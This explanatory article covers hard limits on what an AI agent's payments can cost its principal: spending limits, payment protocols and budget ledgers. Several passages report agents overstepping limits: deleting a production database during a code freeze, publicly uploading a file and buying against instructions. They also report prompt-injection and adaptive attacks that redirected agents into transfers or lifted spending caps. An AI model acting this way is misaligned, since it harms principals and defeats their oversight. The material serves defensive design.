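# Bounding what a principal can lose when an AI agent makes transactions

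## What it means to bound an agent's loss

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools in a loop. It reads the result of one step and picks the next, without a person approving every action. The tools may search the web or edit files, and more and more of them move money. Agents now order supplies, pay for data, trade and accept terms for people and companies. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, which bears the losses if a transaction goes wrong. The counterparty is the other side of the transaction, and may be a person, a company or another agent.

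The running example is a small café whose owner has an agent that orders each month's coffee beans, milk and paper cups from suppliers online. The café's account holds $20,000. The owner is willing to lose up to $600 a month to avoid ordering by hand. That amount, fixed before the agent starts, is the stake.

Some agents pay by card or bank transfer. Others pay over a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that no single computer can rewrite because many computers keep copies and update them by the same rules. A token is a unit of value recorded on a blockchain. It may be the blockchain's own currency, such as SOL on Solana, or represent something else, such as USDC, which its issuer redeems for US dollars. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a secret number used to sign transfers, has complete control of the tokens in the wallet, and no bank can reverse a transfer.

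A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds or moves tokens according to fixed rules. For example, it might release at most $600 in tokens a month. The computers that run the blockchain would reject any withdrawal that exceeded this limit, no matter who had signed it.

### The target

A bound on loss is a statement about everything that could happen. Write *a* for the agent's behaviour, *c* for the behaviour of its counterparties and *S* for the stake. The target is that, for every *a* and every *c* that the stated assumptions allow,

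loss(*a*, *c*) ≤ *S*.

In other words, the worst-case loss is at most the stake. This bound does not involve probabilities. "Every behaviour" includes honest mistakes, an agent under an attacker's control, and an agent whose maker has a secret arrangement with the seller.

A bound on loss depends heavily on its assumptions. These may cover the systems around the agent, such as the bank applying the café's limit correctly or the blockchain continuing to run, but they should not cover the agent itself, because a bound that assumes the agent will follow its instructions assumes away the problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design that demands a machine-checkable proof before each action. Its guarantees hold for every agent, under explicit assumptions that do not mention the agent. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* (2026), an unsigned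 discussion draft, reaches much the same idea from safety engineering and defines safety as "bounded variance with known worst-case outcomes".

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, imagines an agent that issues refunds inside software that permits only one refund per order, up to the purchase price. If a shop has open orders worth $40,000, the agent can refund at most $40,000. The shop can calculate this limit without knowing which model it is running or what its customers have typed.

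### Why a low average is not enough

People more often describe an agent's risk by its expected loss (the average over many runs) or its probability of losing anything than by a bound on its loss. The first two can be low even when the arrangement fails to bound what the principal can lose.

Suppose the café's agent makes 100 purchases a month, and the owner is choosing between two arrangements. In the first, a very reliable agent has access to the whole $20,000, and each purchase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of emptying the account. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action over *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the hazard at each step. With *h* = 1/10,000 and *T* = 100, that is just under 1% a month. In the second arrangement, a much less reliable agent has access to only $600, and it wastes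 all of it in half of all months.

| | Reliable agent, whole account | Poor agent, $600 only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a month | about 1% | 50% |
| Expected loss in a month | about $199 | $300 |
| Worst-case loss in a month | $20,000 | $600 |

The reliable agent is better on the first two rows, but only the second arrangement meets a target of $600. Over a year of 1,200 purchases, the reliable agent's chance of emptying the account also rises to about 11%, if the hazard stays the same. The hazard may well change. According to the same work on financial stability, harmful actions are too rare, and their rate too changeable, for good estimates, and adversaries work to make past estimates wrong. If attackers raise the hazard to 1 in 100, the reliable agent's monthly chance of emptying the account becomes 63% and its expected loss about $12,700, while the worst case in the right-hand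 column is still $600.

Losses of the first kind have already happened. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320. The agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Reports described the transfer as an error.

Average losses still matter to the owner, because a bound does not make an agent spend well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how 12 models spent a client's money on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often a repeat charge or a quote above the list price. The researchers counted the whole cost of a failed payment task as waste, and the cost of a research answer in proportion to the points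 it missed. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, $21.0 of every $100 it spent, and GPT-6 Luna the most, $70.8. These figures carry over only loosely to a café agent, which buys supplies such as milk rather than data, but at those rates an agent that spent its full $600 would waste between $126 and $425 while staying within its bound.

### Why the limit has to sit outside the agent

Training, written instructions and monitoring all make a bad transaction less likely, and a principal would be unwise to go without them, but they do not cap the loss. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that instructions are only text and cannot make an agent comply. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying Trust* that language models' outputs are inherently random, so no training procedure can entirely remove the possibility of failure.

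*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a case from a public database of AI incidents in which no attacker was involved. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent had received and acknowledged the instruction to leave that system alone, but nothing enforced the instruction before the delete command ran.

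Attackers make matters worse through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to redirect its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden text, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. Attackers already use the technique to go after money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In another incident from the paper on agent insurance, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse code message containing a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot,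 a bot with direct access to a wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

Models resist known attacks much better than they used to, but fixed test sets overstate how well a defence works because real attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks off trusted text with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

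The newer models show a milder form of the same gap. On a benchmark of known attacks, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which the security company Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's monitoring, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, reduced the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%. But the attacker needed only one success per scenario, and even with monitoring it got one in 18 of the 40. Anthropic notes that real attackers can seldom practise on the exact target or try so many times. That is a fair reason to expect fewer successes in practice, but a low probability of attack still doesn't limit how much the principal can lose.

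The strongest evidence that a model can resist prompt injection comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, which reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. But no successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and future attacks will not be a random draw from past ones. Attacks on the same model succeeded at least once in 11 of Gray Swan's 40 coding scenarios, even with monitoring on. Attackers are also getting stronger. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of cooperating agents to search for injections that would trigger a harmless but unrelated action. The strongest attackers sometimes succeeded against even the most robust models tested, and every model's resistance fell markedly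 as the attackers became more capable.

A rule in ordinary software produces the same result for the same request every time, and someone can read it and work out what it lets through. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

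The agent must also be unable to change the rule. The draft on trust infrastructure distinguishes containment the agent can influence from containment it cannot. An agent can influence a $600 limit if it has the password to the settings page where the limit is set. It can also influence a limit that the bookkeeper will raise after receiving a persuasive email, since language models are good at writing them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and giving the agent delegated authority instead of the full private key.

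The draft then argues that "there is no hard bound anywhere in the system", because smart contracts have bugs, compilers make mistakes and operators switch off safeguards. This seems right for real systems. The target still stands, since it was conditional from the start, but a bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. A bound is still useful because its assumptions are about a short program that enforces a limit. An engineer can examine that program, whereas nobody can check how a language model would respond to every text it might read.

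### Four terms of loss

Existing work counts loss in different ways, depending on what each mechanism can measure. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a design for checking blockchain transactions before a wallet signs them, starts from the fall in the wallet's value and subtracts payments to approved payees. Under that definition, $600 paid to an approved coffee roaster who ships nothing is no loss at all. This is sensible for a wallet guard, which has no information about deliveries, but the café owner is still out $600. A comparison across mechanisms needs a broader accounting, and the following one is this reference's own, not a standard from the literature:

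**loss = payments made − value received + new obligations + damage to things never staked**

Payments made are whatever leaves the principal's accounts. Value received is what the goods or services are worth to the principal, which in the worst case is zero. New obligations are debts and duties that the agent has taken on and the principal has not yet met; once the principal pays a debt, it counts as a payment made instead. The last term covers things the principal already had and never meant to put at risk, such as files, customer records or a good reputation with suppliers.

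Suppose the café's agent spends $450 on paper cups worth $300 to the café. It also signs a twelve-month contract, at $80 a month, for a service the café has no use for. Then, while tidying some files, it deletes the loyalty-card records, which cost $2,000 to rebuild. The loss is 450 − 300 + 960 + 2,000, or $3,110, although the agent never paid out more than $600. A $600 cap on payments would have worked as intended here. It limits the first term to $600 and, because value received cannot be negative, also limits the first two terms combined to $600. It does not limit the other two, the contract commitment and the cost of rebuilding the records. The test for each mechanism below is which of these four terms it bounds, and under what assumptions.

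### The case for a bound, and a first doubt

The strongest reason to want a bound is that principals increasingly rely on agents they cannot inspect, and a bound does not require them to know how an agent works or whether it is trustworthy. The café owner might hire a purchasing service whose agent runs on the service's own computers and quietly favours suppliers that pay the service a commission. The threat of having to pay compensation does much to make people keep their agreements, but Ciliberto and colleagues note that an AI agent is not generally a legal person who must answer for a breach, and that legal duties would not in themselves give it a reason to comply. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* argues that a good track record is also weak evidence, because the provider can replace the underlying model without notice and an agent with a bad reputation can start again under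 a new name.

There is also an economic argument for bounding the loss. Hua and colleagues, who propose an Agentic Risk Standard that combines escrow with insurance, observe that a principal must often hand over money or access before anyone can check the work. If the possible loss has no known limit, a rational principal will delegate only trivial tasks. A known limit would let people delegate more, but if it is too tight, such as $1 of spending a day, the agent is very safe but of little use.

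The first doubt about a stake is whether it counts every kind of loss, since someone has to choose which losses to include. Hua and colleagues restrict their model to monetary assets, and say in a footnote that extending it to other assets would depend heavily on context and on the person. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also covers non-monetary losses. It proves that the damage from a compromised agent stays within that agent's permissions and remaining budget, where each resource uses up budget according to a weight between 0 and 1. The operators' infrastructure assigns those weights at deployment. If it gives the customer database a weight near zero, the theorem still holds but barely protects the database.

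Some losses involve no payment, so a payment limit cannot prevent them. According to the paper on agent insurance, an OpenAI agent in training found that its collaborators could not open a local workbook, so it uploaded the file to a public hosting service and created a link that anyone could use. If the café's agent had done the same with the payroll, it would have exposed the file without spending any of the owner's $600.

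## Spending limits on an agent's account

A spending limit is a maximum on an agent's payments, enforced by software outside the agent. It is the most direct way to bound the first term of loss, payments made. The café owner might allow the agent $200 a day. The café could still lose more than $200, because a thief might use the agent's key for days before the owner notices, and because someone has the power to raise the limit.

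### One payment through the checks

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of smart contracts that works as a bank for agents. The owner deposits tokens and registers a mandate, a record of what the agent may pay. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the account the agent may spend from, the permitted payees, a maximum for each payment, an allowance for each time window (such as a day), and the mandate's start and end dates. Only the owner can register or revoke a mandate.

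Suppose the café's mandate permits three suppliers, $150 per payment and $200 a day. The agent wants to pay a coffee roaster $120, so it signs a request with its own key. The request gives the mandate, the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The contract then checks that:

1. the owner has registered the mandate and has not revoked it;
2. the signature comes from the key in the mandate, and the one-time number is new, so that nobody can submit the same request twice;
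3. the request and the mandate are both in date;
4. the roaster is a permitted payee;
5. $120 is within the per-payment limit;
6. $120 plus the agent's earlier spending that day is at most $200;
7. the account holds at least $120.

If the agent had already spent $90 that day, the contract would reject the payment, because the day's total would reach $210.

When every check passes, the contract counts the $120 against the day's allowance and deducts it from the balance before sending any tokens. If it sent the tokens first, a malicious recipient's program could call the contract again during the transfer and collect a second payment from the same allowance. The contract takes the paying account from the mandate rather than the request, so a thief with the café agent's key cannot draw on anyone else's money.

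### What a thief with the agent's key can take

From these checks Xiang and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose a thief controls the agent's key from the moment of the theft until the owner's revocation takes effect. The total that leaves the account under that mandate is at most

min{balance, window allowance × (⌈time to revocation ÷ window length⌉ + 1)}.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, and the balance includes any money that arrives during the theft. The bound also holds if the agent signs bad payments by mistake or because of prompt injection, since the contract applies the same checks to every request signed with that key.

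The bound holds because the thief can take at most one allowance per window. The "+1" is needed because a theft can start partway through a window. Suppose each window starts at midnight, the thief gets the key at 11 p.m. on Monday, and the owner revokes the mandate 60 hours later, at 11 a.m. on Thursday. Sixty hours is two and a half days, which rounds up to three, but the theft touches four calendar days, and the thief can take $200 on each. If the theft had started at 9 a.m. on Monday, the same 60 hours would have touched only three days, but a worst-case bound has to allow for the worst starting time.

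| Time from theft to revocation | Windows the theft can touch | Most that a limit of $200 a day permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 | $400 |
| 48 hours | 3 | $600 |
| 60 hours | 4 | $800 |
| 30 days | 31 | $6,200 |

If revocation takes 60 hours, the daily limit alone would allow a loss of $800, which is more than the café's $600 stake. With only $600 in the account, the bound is min{$600, $800}, or $600. An automatic top-up of $200 a day from the café's main account would raise the worst case back to $800, because the thief could take the new money too.

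The owner could keep the loss to $600 in other ways. A limit of $150 a day would do so, since four windows at $150 come to $600, but the agent could no longer place two $100 orders on the same day. A rolling window, which counts all spending in the previous 24 hours at each payment, would also hold a 60-hour theft to $600, but the contract would have to store the time of every payment. Revoking within 48 hours works only if somebody notices the theft. An expiry date works even if nobody does, because the contract rejects requests under an expired mandate, but the exposure starts again if the owner issues a new mandate to the same stolen key.

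A daily limit is also a poor substitute for a monthly one. Even without theft, a careless agent with a $200 daily limit could waste $6,000 in a 30-day month. The café's stake is $600 a month, so the owner should put no more than that into the account each month.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the contracts run as published and that the token keeps its value. The bound also requires the owner's own key to stay safe, since whoever holds it can register new mandates. Losses can continue until the revocation takes effect on the blockchain, so an attacker who can delay that transaction gains time. The window part of the bound covers only one mandate. If the café has two agents that share an account, a thief with both keys has two allowances, though the shared balance still caps the total.

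### Where each payment system puts the limit

AgentBank is a research prototype. The systems that agents use in late 2026 put the limit in different places, so the owner has to rely on different parties to enforce it.

| Arrangement | What enforces the limit | Most the agent can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefunded wallet | The blockchain, which rejects payments above the balance | Everything in the wallet, plus top-ups |
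| Smart account with a restricted key | The account's smart contract | The balance or the permitted allowances, whichever is smaller |
| Single-use card | The card issuer | The limit on each card, times the number of cards the agent can get |
| AP2 mandate | The companies that check the mandate before paying | The mandate's budget, if a checker keeps a correct total |
| x402 payment | Nothing in x402 itself | Whatever the wallet behind it permits |

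A prefunded wallet is the easiest spending limit to reason about. The agent has full control of the wallet, and the café's owner puts in only what the business can afford to lose. Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent all its tokens to a stranger, had full control of a far larger balance.

A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a restricted one. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), describes how the contract checks each operation against the owner's rules before carrying it out. The rules can limit both single payments and the running total. According to Xiang and colleagues, a smart account with such a policy enforces the same loss bound as AgentBank.

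A single-use card number works for one purchase, up to an amount the cardholder chooses. But if the agent can request new cards without approval, its total spending has no limit. Cards are also poorly suited to small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a flat fee of $0.30, which Visa lists for some US debit payments, would take nearly all of a $0.31 payment. An agent that pays a few cents for each request to a data service therefore needs another payment method.

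### x402

x402 is a protocol for such small payments, and its name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) sets out its three steps. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and a company known as a facilitator verifies the payment and settles it on the blockchain, in practice in USDC.

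In x402, the agent's signature fixes the amount of one payment, so the facilitator cannot take more than the agent signed for. The signature does not stop the agent from signing more payments, so an agent can empty a prefunded wallet in a burst of small, valid payments that no person approves. *Hardening x402* (2026) mentions spending limits among the controls that the application around x402 has to provide.

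### AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for showing that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) traces such a purchase step by step. In the café's case, the agent would first draft an *open mandate*, which states the limits on what it may buy and includes the agent's public key. The owner approves it on a screen that must run on ordinary code, with no language model. Later the agent fills a basket at the roaster's shop, and the shop signs the order. The agent signs a *closed mandate* for that exact order and sends both mandates to a credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The provider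 checks the order against the owner's limits and issues a payment credential for that order alone. This resembles a single-use card, except that the provider also checks the owner's conditions.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification lets the owner set permitted payees, a range for the amount of each payment, dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. Unlike AgentBank's allowance, the budget does not refill. A $600 budget caps the loss at $600 however long a theft goes unnoticed, so the café does not need fast revocation. This cap depends on an accurate running total. The specification requires the checker to add each new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate, but a checker that lacks a record of some of them will undercount. Overlapping payments and late charges make it even harder to keep the total accurate.

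To prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several different orders, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. A hijacked agent would ignore this rule, so the companies on the other side of the transaction have to enforce the limit by refusing reused mandates. Aviv and colleagues list that refusal among AP2's security requirements.

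The specification is also unclear about units, which could lead to errors in a limit. It defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and it states no unit for the budget. If one program writes the café's $600 limit as 60,000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $60,000.

Payee lists may also be less reliable than the specification suggests. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that version 0.2 does not enforce payee restrictions, although the published text defines a list of allowed payees and requires the credential provider to check every constraint. An owner who relies on such a list needs to know that the provider checks it.

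In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. By November, Google was using the protocol for purchases by its Gemini assistant. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that users can set a hard spending cap in advance. Such a cap bounds the loss only if the payment software, rather than Gemini, enforces it. AP2 can also supply the limit that x402 lacks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away.

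### Who may change the limit

According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the models they tested could get a spending limit lifted when the models had access to the means of approval. An agent must therefore not control its own limit, even indirectly.

In *AESP* (Wang, 2026), the agent can request a higher limit, but the change takes effect only when the owner's device sends a message signed with the owner's key. Raising a limit also requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The running total of past payments is kept in storage that the agent's software cannot write to. Otherwise, an agent could get around the $200 limit by resetting the total to zero.

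The software that signs payments also reads the payee and amount from the transaction itself instead of accepting the agent's description. Otherwise an agent could describe a $20 payment to the roaster and get a signature on a $2,000 payment to somebody else. As Wang states, the guarantee is void if the agent has any other route to the signing key. Payments that fail a check go to the owner for approval, so the owner can lose at most the limit plus whatever they can be persuaded to approve.

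Changing the list of payees can raise the total an agent can spend, even if no individual limit changes. Dakota, a payments provider, documents limits that apply to each payee separately. If the café allows $200 a month for each of three suppliers, the total is $600, and adding a fourth supplier raises it to $800. Replacing a supplier can also raise the total for the month, because the new one starts with an unspent budget. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. It always allows a payee to be removed, since that can only lower the total.

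### A balance that the owner cannot withdraw

A prefunded wallet has to hold enough for its agent's busiest day, so most of its money is idle most of the time. AgentBank lets many agents draw on one pool, since they seldom all need money at once. Xiang and colleagues wrote a working version in 466 lines of code and tested it with random sequences of operations, though nobody has audited it. In their simulation of 1,000 agents belonging to 100 owners, the pool needed 52–77% less idle money than separate wallets to cover a day's payments 99% of the time. The saving was largest when the agents' needs were independent and smallest when many agents tended to spend on the same days.

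Much of that saving does not require a bank. Idle money fell by 23–46% when each owner's ten agents shared one account. The simulation used synthetic payments because most recorded x402 activity does not reflect real demand. A café with a single agent would gain little directly, because in the version that Xiang and colleagues evaluated, the bank's operator keeps the income from investing the pool.

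The pool earns that income by lending out part of the deposits, which creates a risk the loss bound does not cover. In the simulation, the bank placed money with Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts. Aave's depositors can withdraw only what borrowers have not taken. On 18 April 2026, an attacker exploited another blockchain project, KelpDAO. For the next four days, borrowers held 99.87% of the USDC in Aave's market on Ethereum, and depositors with $1.89 billion there could not withdraw. The amount available to withdraw fell from $534 million to less than $25,000.

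A spending limit would have worked as intended throughout the freeze, but it only caps what leaves an account through the agent and does not ensure that the owner can get the rest back. Xiang and colleagues replayed the freeze with simulated customers withdrawing 10% or 25% of the bank's initial deposits in a day. With 10% of deposits in reserve, the bank failed to make 0.4% of payments by value at the lower withdrawal rate and 3.9% at the higher one. A 30% reserve prevented all failures in both cases but cut the bank's annual return from 4.24% to 3.30%. The researchers counted 46 such freezes across 64 lending pools since 2022.

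The bank could also lose the money. If its assets fell to 95% of what it owed, AgentBank's default rule would pay every customer 95 cents on the dollar, provided the bank recognised the loss at once. A café with its whole $20,000 on deposit would lose $1,000, even if its agent had paid no one. If the bank recognised the loss late, customers who withdrew first would get all their money, leaving less for the rest. In the simulation, automated customers emptied the reserve within 27 seconds of the bad news, too quickly for a café owner to react.

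Keeping only the stake on deposit limits this damage. If the café has $600 in the bank, theft and bank failure together cannot take more than that. But a freeze on the account could still leave the café without milk on a Saturday, and the size of the deposit doesn't limit the sales it would lose.

### Permitted payments that buy nothing

A spending limit doesn't ensure that the café gets anything for its money. If the roaster takes the café's $120 and ships nothing, the payment still passes all seven checks, and so does every later payment until the money runs out. Restricting payments to a list of payees helps against theft, because a thief can profit only by controlling or colluding with a supplier on the list. But a listed supplier may itself be dishonest, so in the worst case the café spends all $600 and receives nothing.

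A gap remains even when suppliers are honest, because the limits in a mandate capture only part of what the owner wants. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "weak intent binding". In AP2, the payment mandate and the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, contain the same digital fingerprint of the order the shop signed, so nobody can move the payment to a different basket. But the basket is tied much more loosely to the owner's purpose. Aviv and colleagues observe that the catalogue pages, search results and messages that shape a basket all come before the signature, which does not protect them.

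Suppose the owner wants paper cups that fit the café's lids, but the mandate specifies only "this supplier, up to $150". Hidden text in the supplier's catalogue steers the agent to cups of the wrong size. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, but the owner can't use the cups. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their test system.

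An agent can buy something its user did not want even when no attacker is involved. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, relying on permission to shop that the user gave weeks earlier. A $30 limit would not have stopped the order, and the instruction not to buy never reached the shop or the payment service. Disputes over such purchases are partly a legal matter, but the article also proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "no purchase", which the user would approve before the agent starts. Such a limit would have prevented the shirt order. This approach would help less if a café owner asked for beans that regular customers will like, because no payment company can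 check whether an order meets that request.

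## Keeping a total budget when payments overlap

One way to track a total budget, such as the café's $600 a month, is to subtract each receipt as it arrives. This works if the agent makes one payment at a time, every payment finishes immediately and nobody adds a charge afterwards. When payments overlap, the receipts don't yet include everything the agent has committed to spend, so the agent can exceed the budget even though every payment passes the check.

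### How counting receipts fails

Suppose the café's agent starts two sub-agents and directs one to buy milk and the other to buy cups. Both check the budget at the same moment and see $150 left. Each spends $120, for a total of $240, which is $90 too much. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on whether one sub-agent records its payment before the other checks the budget.

Showing agents the current total does not reliably prevent overspending. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested teams of three agents that could run 20 commands between them. The teams exceeded this limit in all five trials without a live count, and in four of five with one. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per arrangement is a small sample, but Heng also proves that payments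 that each pass a separate check can together exceed a shared total. Either one program has to control the total, or somebody has to divide it among the agents beforehand.

Late charges can push spending over the budget even with a single agent. Suppose the agent books a hotel room for its owner. The hotel charges $150 at checkout and another $30 for the minibar a week later, when the agent has finished the task and spent the rest of the money. According to *Issuing transactions*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, sellers normally collect an approved card payment within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. The card's spending controls apply only at the time the issuer approves the payment, and cancelling the card afterwards does not stop the seller from collecting.

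An agent that retries a payment can pay for the same thing twice. If the connection drops while the agent is paying $150 for milk, the agent gets no receipt and, as Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains, may have no way to know whether the payment went through. If it pays again, the café may spend $300 on one order.

### Reserving before paying

The remedy is to count money when the agent commits it rather than when the receipt arrives. A reservation does this by setting aside an amount from the budget before anyone issues the payment that may use it. Ciliberto and colleagues work out the method for payments with a set maximum, such as those made with single-use cards or payment mandates. The method is part of their larger system for checking an agent's actions, but it also works by itself.

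Software outside the agent keeps a ledger with one entry per payment, which records an identifier, the payee and a limit. To pay a supplier up to $120, the software first adds a $120 entry and only then asks the payment provider to issue a card or mandate for that amount. For each payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the amount reserved in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the limit the provider has issued and *a*ⱼ the total the supplier has charged. At every moment,

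*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

Adding this up over all payments, with *B* as the budget, gives

total charges ≤ total reservations ≤ *B*.

The software guarantees the last step by refusing any new payment that would push total reservations above *B*. The rest of the chain depends on two conditions:

- **Reservation discipline.** Only this software can ask for payments, and it always records the entry first. It never removes or lowers an entry or changes an issued limit, and a retry reuses the original identifier.
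- **Service condition.** The provider never lets the charges on a payment exceed its limit, including fees and retries, and accepts no charge without an issued payment.

The first condition gives *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ. *u*ⱼ is zero before the provider issues anything and stays fixed afterwards, while *r*ⱼ never falls. The second condition gives *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ.

Here is the café's ledger partway through the month:

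| Payment | Reserved | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee roaster | $120 | $118 |
| Hotel | $180 | $150 |
| Milk, connection lost | $150 | no receipt |
| Total | $450 | $268 |

The ledger shows $150 left because it counts outstanding charges as well as receipts. A program that counted only receipts would show $332 left, and if the agent spent all of that, the café would pay $782 once the outstanding charges arrived. When the two sub-agents each ask for $120, the first request raises the ledger's total to $570, and the software refuses the second because it would raise the total to $690. This works only if the software checks the total and adds the entry in one step that no other request can interrupt, which programmers arrange with a lock.

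The bound also holds after the task ends. If nobody can issue new payments after the ledger closes, the existing reservations cover any late charges, such as the minibar, even if the software is no longer running.

### What happens when a condition fails

The order of the two steps matters because the software could crash between them. Suppose the software asked for a $120 card first and crashed before writing the entry. After restarting, it would still find $450 reserved and might approve another $120. The café could then owe $690.

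Lowering an entry too early is just as harmful. If the software cut the hotel's entry to $150 after checkout, the agent could spend the freed $30 before the minibar charge arrived, and the total could reach $630. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a similar mistake with timeouts. Two workers share a budget of two paid actions, one each. Worker B uses its action. Worker A sends a payment but never receives the reply, so the controlling program gives up on A and returns its action to the common budget. B uses that action too, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two, although nobody handed out more than the budget allowed.

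In Zhu and Wang's design, a payment with an unknown outcome therefore stays reserved, however much time passes. The system releases the money only if it has proof that the payment did not happen and that the provider will reject the old request if it arrives later. If no answer ever comes, the system writes the amount off.

If a retry reuses the original request's identifier, the provider can recognise the repeat and not pay again. If the software gives the retry a new identifier and a new entry, the café may pay twice, but the total stays within the budget. Without the new entry, no money is reserved for the second payment.

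Providers also may not keep identifiers indefinitely. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeated request as new. A retry two days later could therefore bring the total charged for the milk to $300, when only $150 was reserved. Stripe advises retrying with the same identifier for at most 24 hours and then checking the outcome some other way.

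Some providers let sellers charge more than the approved amount. PayPal's *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED* gives a default ceiling of 115% of the order, although local rules in some places, including countries under the European payments law PSD2, forbid any excess. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* warns that a charge can exceed the card's spending limit by up to 15% for hotels and by up to 15% or $75, whichever is greater, for car rental. Ciliberto and colleagues solve this by reserving the limit plus the permitted excess. A $180 hotel booking then needs $207, and a $100 van rental needs $175. If every payment could run 15% over, the café could issue limits totalling only about $521 from its $600.

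As with any spending limit, the bound also fails if the agent can reach the payment credentials or edit the ledger.

### Costs that keep running

Some purchases have no fixed price, because the bill grows until somebody stops the service. Suppose the café's agent rents cloud servers to forecast milk demand, with $100 of the budget set aside for them. Stopping a server takes time, and the provider charges for that time too. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require that, at every moment,

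*b* + *r* × *h* ≤ *B*,

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* is the highest rate at which it can grow and *h* is the longest time a shutdown can take. The product *r* × *h* is a shutdown reserve, which the agent may not spend. With servers at $6 an hour and a shutdown of up to half an hour, the reserve is $3.

The rule also holds throughout the shutdown. After ten minutes, the bill has grown by at most $1 and the reserve needed for the remaining twenty minutes is $2, so the sum of the bill and the reserve has not risen.

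A program that checks the bill once an hour needs a stricter test for leaving the servers running, because it can't act again for another hour. It has to allow for an hour and a half of charges, or $9.

| Bill so far | Highest final bill if shutdown starts now | Highest final bill if it starts in an hour | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $83 | $89 | Keep running |
| $91 | $94 | $100 | Keep running |
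| $95 | $98 | $104 | Stop now |

The agent can also use up the reserve by renting more servers. At $95, doubling the rate to $12 an hour would raise the reserve to $6 and the total to $101, so the software would refuse.

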